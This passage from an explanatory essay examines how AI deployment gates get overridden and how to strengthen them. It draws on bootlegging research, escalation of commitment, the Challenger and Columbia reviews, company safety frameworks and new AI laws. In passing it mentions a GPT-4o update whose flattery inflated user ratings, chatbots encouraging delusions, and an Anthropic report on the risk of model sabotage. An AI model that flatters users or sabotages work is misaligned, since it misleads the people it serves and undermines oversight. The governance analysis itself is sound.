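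### Unauthorized projects that paid off

The best evidence for breaking rules comes from *Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014), a study of "bootlegging", in which employees work on ideas for the company's benefit but without official support, often hiding the work from senior managers. The study surveyed all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the technical career track of one large multinational, which it calls Neptune. Of these, 408 replied, and the data were complete for 238.

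Three years before the survey, these employees had spent an average of 14 percent of their working time on hidden, unofficial projects. Spending 23 percent instead of 14 was associated with a 17 percent higher probability of receiving the company's top innovation rating, which managers awarded for results such as new products. Past ratings did not predict later work on hidden projects, which suggests that the projects helped people succeed and were not just a privilege of those who had already succeeded.

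The interviews show that bootlegging helped by letting people develop an idea until it was strong enough to pass a review it would have failed earlier. One engineer, whose managers had rejected a product, made some by hand and gave it to ten local people, nine of whom loved it. The engineer said that returning with data "changes the whole power balance".

But the benefit appeared only in some parts of the company. Extra bootlegging made no difference to a person's chances of a top rating in units that rarely produced top-rated work, or in units where few colleagues bootlegged. Neptune also tightened its control over early research partway through the study, and employees who increased their bootlegging over this period were less likely to get a top rating.

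Criscuolo and colleagues warn against generalizing from one company, and they had no comparison group exempt from the tighter rules. They also measured success by individuals' ratings, which would not capture time that colleagues wasted on someone else's failed secret project. *The nature of underground innovation* (De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) adds that some hidden projects do not fit the picture of employees pursuing the company's goals without permission.

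The study supports secret AI prototypes much more strongly than secret AI deployments. Neptune's bootleggers mostly did early research and then took the results to the managers who could approve or reject them. An engineer who tests a model on old data over a weekend is doing something similar. De Freitas did roughly the same when he started Google's chatbot as a side project, though he may not have needed to hide it, because Google at one time let staff spend a fifth of their hours on personal projects. Putting an unapproved model in front of patients or the public is different, because it skips the review that Neptune's engineers were preparing for. Even the ten people who tried the handmade product knew they had been asked to test it.

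### Why failing projects keep their backers

An override is easier to defend if the champion will stop when the evidence turns against the deployment. Research on "escalation of commitment", the tendency to persist with a failing course of action, gives reason to doubt that they will.

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, gave 142 business students and midlevel managers a case about a company that could spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for trucks. Two years after the imaginary launch, the valve had won much less of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody could correct, and the figures showed that the company would do better to drop it and sell the equipment. Of the 130 participants who had favored the launch or seemed likely to, 68 (52 percent) chose to continue. In an earlier study with a similar case, in every condition,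 at least 45 percent of senior managers chose to continue, while all 20 academic experts who saw the financial figures chose to stop.

A common explanation is that people persist to justify their own earlier decision. To test this, Biyalogorsky and colleagues had some participants make the launch decision, with a promotion at stake, while others only gave anonymous opinions to a boss who decided. Having made the decision had no significant effect of its own once the analysis accounted for what participants believed about the product, but early optimism did. Participants who began with high hopes interpreted the same bad figures more favorably and gave less weight to whichever part of the business had disappointed them.

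The older explanation is also in doubt for another reason. It draws heavily on an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the experiment, one with mixed results and one that failed. Optimism has stronger support. A research review described by the University of Delaware found that positivity was the only factor that appeared consistently, in settings from failing start-ups to Mount Everest climbs in bad weather.

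If optimism is the cause, replacing the champion with a colleague who shares it will not help much. *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* (Royer, 2003) describes how the electronics company RCA kept investing in its videodisc player after all its competitors had abandoned the technology by 1977. Some experts had considered the technology obsolete when RCA built its first prototype in 1970. In the failures Royer studied, managers shared a fervent belief in the project and were neither incompetent nor buried in bureaucracy. The belief usually started with a champion and often spread to the top of the company.

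Gates do not reliably break this belief. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, examined how the phone maker Sony Ericsson chose which projects to fund. The company reviewed projects in stages to avoid committing too much too soon. Early on, there was too much uncertainty for anyone to easily show that a project's business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing and tended not to update the case. If they did revise it downward, the extra attention seemed to make cancellation less likely. The researchers found the same three patterns at a second company.

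OpenAI's 2024 launch of GPT-4o resembles the later stages of such a project, since the company sent out invitations to the launch party before safety testing began. MD Anderson extended its IBM contract 12 times. The invitations and extensions made stopping more awkward, though they don't prove that optimism distorted anyone's judgment.

These studies did not examine AI systems and mostly concern projects whose failure would cost the company money. Their lesson about persistence may apply more strongly to AI when the harm falls on other people, because a company has less reason to notice it. The managers in the valve experiment received figures showing that their product was failing, but the supporters of OpenAI's 2025 update saw user ratings that the model's flattery had probably inflated.

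## How to build a gate that withstands pressure

NASA lost the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003 after engineers raised doubts and managers went ahead. All seven astronauts aboard each shuttle died. Investigators examined both decisions in detail, so the two cases are some of the best evidence on how reviews give way under pressure and what might strengthen them.

### Reviewers who do not depend on the champion

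In January 2003, a piece of foam from *Columbia*'s fuel tank hit the shuttle's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The damaged wing failed as *Columbia* returned to Earth on February 1. The accident investigation board found that the shuttle program controlled the technical rules as well as the schedule and budget. The managers who most needed a launch could therefore waive a safety requirement for themselves.

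The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA adopted a version of this in which engineering, safety and medical officials work beside each project but report through a separate chain of command. If they disagree with the project manager, the dispute goes up both chains until someone senior enough settles it. A champion then has little power over reviewers and cannot pick a lenient one.

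In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, each recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because more foam might break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained his reasons publicly. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew safely that July. The safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since shuttles had often shed foam and landed safely. But he knew exactly what his reviewers thought, and it is unclear whether the Google executives who approved Bard knew what theirs thought.

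Independent reviewers are expensive because an organization has to pay a second set of experts. They may also know less about the project than the people building it. Their budget needs protection as well as their independence. For example, Pete Hegseth cut most of the Pentagon testing office's staff without changing the office's legal independence.

AI companies have started to bring in outsiders. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), organizations that review its risk reports may have no financial interest in the company, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the choice of reviewer. These rules make it hard for Anthropic to pick a friendly reviewer. But the policy requires outside review only in limited cases, such as when the Trust asks for it. Reviewers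 also have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after executives have approved the report.

### Who has to prove what

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints stiffened in the cold. The engineers did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, and the forecast was far colder. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

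Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the company reversed its advice. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that a launch was safe. Mulloy testified that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. He had a point about the timing, which is a good reason to set such limits months earlier, when no launch is pending. The *Columbia* board found that engineers again had to prove danger.

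The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it was when testers had doubts about the 2025 update to GPT-4o. If OpenAI had required the update's supporters to show that it did not flatter people, they would have had to run the missing test for flattery. Putting the burden on champions also gives them less reason to rush reviewers, because an unfinished test counts against the launch.

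OpenAI applies this principle to some severe dangers. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

Nobody can prove a system completely safe, so a gate with no defined standard of proof might never open. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Instead of relying on that judgment alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A more practical standard is to stay within the range already tested. Thiokol's engineers did this with their 53-degree limit, and a hospital can do it by using a model only for the kinds of patients it has been tested on.

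### A signature with an expiry date

A good risk acceptance names the one official accountable for the risk, describes the defect, and states who may use the system and under what conditions. It also sets a date when permission ends, and the system has to stop then unless someone renews it. This prevents a temporary waiver from quietly becoming permanent.

An expiry date on a waiver does little if renewal becomes a habit. In 1985, after O-ring damage on earlier flights, Mulloy's office placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for every flight that followed, including *Challenger*'s last. Each safe landing made the next waiver look more reasonable, although the joint had not improved. Renewal should require new evidence about the defect and, preferably, approval from a second official who did not sign the original waiver.

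OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. For its most capable models in the European Union, it decides every six months whether to update its risk report. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, among other exceptions. These practices resemble an expiring risk acceptance, but OpenAI's framework doesn't set a date when approval lapses or require one named person to sign.

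The main drawback is that a useful system may shut down because an official is on vacation. A short automatic extension for systems already in use would solve this, as long as it can be used only once. Officials who must sign personally may also become too cautious.

### Triggers based on what a system does

Reclassifying a system can get it past a gate that depends on a label, as with Watson at MD Anderson and the Veterans Affairs chatbots. If connecting to patient records or influencing treatment triggers the review instead, the label matters much less.

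OpenAI's framework uses triggers of this kind. A model reaches the highest of three levels for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic applies its reporting rules to some models it uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research fully autonomously. A team cannot avoid those rules by saying it has not released the model.

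Someone still has to decide whether a trigger applies. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and approves relevant releases. This gives one person a lot of power, although staff can report a suspected breach to someone else. A better arrangement would let a reviewer who disagrees about whether a trigger applies refer the question to a second person before release.

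Updates to existing models are another weak point, as the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo showed. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed, but it does not commit to running them.

Broad triggers catch many harmless systems, so the gate needs a quick way to clear low-risk ones. Narrow triggers miss any danger that nobody thought to list. OpenAI's framework, for example, mostly covers disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions would probably not reach that level, no matter how many times this happened.

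### Records that directors can inspect

Helen Toner could check Sam Altman's report of an approval against the safety board's records, and Mira Murati could ask OpenAI's lawyers. Such checks should not depend on who happens to have access.

An organization can protect its gate with a register in which reviewers enter their own decisions, conditions and objections. Directors can open it without asking anyone, and a champion cannot edit it. If an executive revises a risk evaluation, as Jen Gennai did for Google's Bard, the register keeps both versions. Such a record could have helped NASA in 1986, when the senior officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it.

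Anthropic has adopted part of this design. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must send each approved risk report, along with the internal criticism of it, to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so if an executive left out a serious objection, someone might notice. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director.

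Records can also make reviewers less frank. An engineer who expects a court to read a comment years later may write less or ask a lawyer to soften the wording. Busy directors may not read a 200-page report, so a one-page register of each decision and any dissent, backed by the full documents, would be more useful to them.

### A fast route for urgent needs

In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested more than 1,100 armored vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs. The request stalled at headquarters, and the Pentagon did not make these vehicles its top purchasing priority until 2007. It then bought thousands within a few years, from several manufacturers at once, and continued testing during production. The delay is a strong example of a gate holding back something useful, though a purchasing bureaucracy caused it, not testers who had found a defect.

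Congress had already created a faster route in a 2002 law on urgent military purchases. The testing office carried out a quick assessment, and the person deciding on deployment had to be told of any known deficiencies, though these did not automatically block the equipment. The law also limited how many units the military could buy this way. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum on waivers contains no comparable duty to report deficiencies.

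A fast route removes the best excuse for using a system before review. For AI, it could allow a small deployment after a two-day check of the most serious hazards but before full testing. Every champion may then call their project urgent. The organization can limit this by requiring someone outside the project to confirm the need, and by closing the route automatically after a few months. Pentagon rules similarly call for a later decision on whether to drop an urgently acquired system, keep it as it is or turn it into a regular program.

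Critics often object that strong gates protect large incumbents and lead everyone else to deploy AI in secret. The concern about incumbents has some merit, since small hospitals already struggle to validate models. Hussein and colleagues recommend five levels of oversight that hospitals can work through as their resources allow. Lighter checks for low-risk systems would also help, but a fixed cost will always hurt a small organization more.

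An approval route that takes only days would remove much of the reason to hide the use of a tool, except for someone who expects the tool to fail its review.

### Staged release with conditions for withdrawal

In a staged release, a system goes first to a small group and expands only if it meets conditions the organization wrote down in advance. For example, a hospital might give a note-writing tool to 20 doctors and withdraw it if reviewers find more than two serious omissions in 300 notes. A named person outside the project would have the authority to turn it off. Setting the limit beforehand matters because people who believe in a project tend to excuse bad results, as the research on failing projects found.

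The size of each stage limits what it can reveal. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 1,000. The chance that a trial includes at least one such user is:

1,000 users: 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63
3,000 users: 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

A trial of 1,000 people would therefore miss the fault more than a third of the time, even if someone noticed every case of harm. If staff notice only half of the cases, the trial has to be twice as large to have the same chance of catching the fault.

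Hussein and colleagues report that hospital frameworks recommend having a way to abort if major errors appear. Microsoft says it released Bing Chat incrementally to deal with emerging problems before more people got access, but its account does not mention any results that would have stopped the expansion. OpenAI took only about a day to restore an older version of GPT-4o, but it had not decided beforehand how much flattery would require doing so.

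Staging delays the benefits for everyone outside the first group. It also cannot make a first use safe if the harm would be permanent, so it is a poor substitute for testing a weapon before its first strike.

### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three companies now publish frameworks for releasing their most capable models. All three leave the ordinary decision to people inside the company.

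| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest framework | Preparedness Framework, with a legal supplement from May 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff | Staff who prepare a safety case |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
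| Who can step in | Board committee, which can delay a release | Board and Trust, whose approval is required in some cases | Presumably Google's senior management |

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, says that the committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns.

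*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Sam Altman no longer sits on this committee and that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. It also reports that OpenAI did not name the members of the advisory group. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they added another protection by requiring its directors to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, in safety and security decisions (Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026)).

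In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team behind these reviews and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The committee has the same formal power, but the committee depends on staff who can find problems and have time to explain them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the board and the Trust normally hear about it afterwards. But the board and the Trust must both approve in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. The extra check is well placed, because a competitor's release is one of the most tempting reasons to lower a standard.

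Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Trust also controls Anthropic's board. The Trust's members own no shares in the company, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic weakened a different part of its gate in February 2026. In its earlier policy, the company had promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to its full recommendations alone, because if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. That could be true, but it lets each company cite the others as a reason to proceed. The board must approve any change to the policy, and Anthropic publishes each version, so outsiders can at least see what it has loosened.

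At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026*. A council that includes senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements the forum. A model that needs a safety case can reach general release only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approves that case (ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*). An outsider cannot tell from this phrase who could refuse. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and says the framework relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

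### Has any of these gates stopped a launch?

In the clearest recent delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and said it might extend the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in releases, but other reports describe a delay in training.

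This shows that a leading company can slow down voluntarily. Investors may not have minded much, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. But Amodei announced the slowdown himself, so it does not show that Anthropic's reviewers could have stopped a launch he wanted. The same applies to Altman's decision in July 2025 to delay a downloadable OpenAI model for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model the following month.

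A case in which reviewers stopped an eager chief executive would be much stronger evidence. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that his committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, so the interview isn't evidence either way.

Some critics are largely right that no internal gate can bind a chief executive or a founder who controls the board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of its votes, so they can choose the directors who oversee Google. OpenAI's directors did not answer to Altman, but when they removed him, he returned within a week. Anthropic's Trust has the formal power to replace directors, but that power might also fail if employees and investors sided with the chief executive.

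Only someone outside the company can issue a binding refusal to a person who controls it, but an internal gate can make an override harder to hide. A chief executive who rejects a written warning leaves evidence for directors, courts and regulators, and cannot later claim that nobody raised the danger.

### What outside law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The framework is legally binding until the company publishes a change and its reasons, so a chief executive can no longer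 quietly drop a commitment in it.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report internally and update their directors on the reports every quarter. An employee who knew of something like the India test could therefore reach the directors without going through the chief executive. The protection covers only people responsible for critical safety risks, not every engineer who notices something wrong.

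New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It lacks whistleblower protections like California's.

The European Union gives its regulator more direct power. Its AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large could matter even to a very rich company, whereas $1 million would not.

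Companies can show they meet the EU's rules by following its code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The code asks companies to assess severe risks before release and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. For European purposes, OpenAI has made the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks. EU whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

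None of these laws would have covered most of the eight cases. They focus on a few large developers and the most severe harms, so they would not require a hospital to validate a sepsis model, and the EU's act excludes military uses. Apart from the Commission's power over the European market, they mostly require companies to disclose their plans and follow them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes that American law go further, with required testing, audits and outside evaluators embedded in companies. His own company would be bound by these rules too, though a large company can afford them more easily than a new competitor.

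There is little enforcement to judge these laws by, because California's has been in force for only eleven months and the Commission has been able to issue fines for only four. An early dispute shows that punishing companies for breaking their own commitments, while encouraging them to comply, also gives them a reason to write vaguer commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, which it did not believe this one could do.
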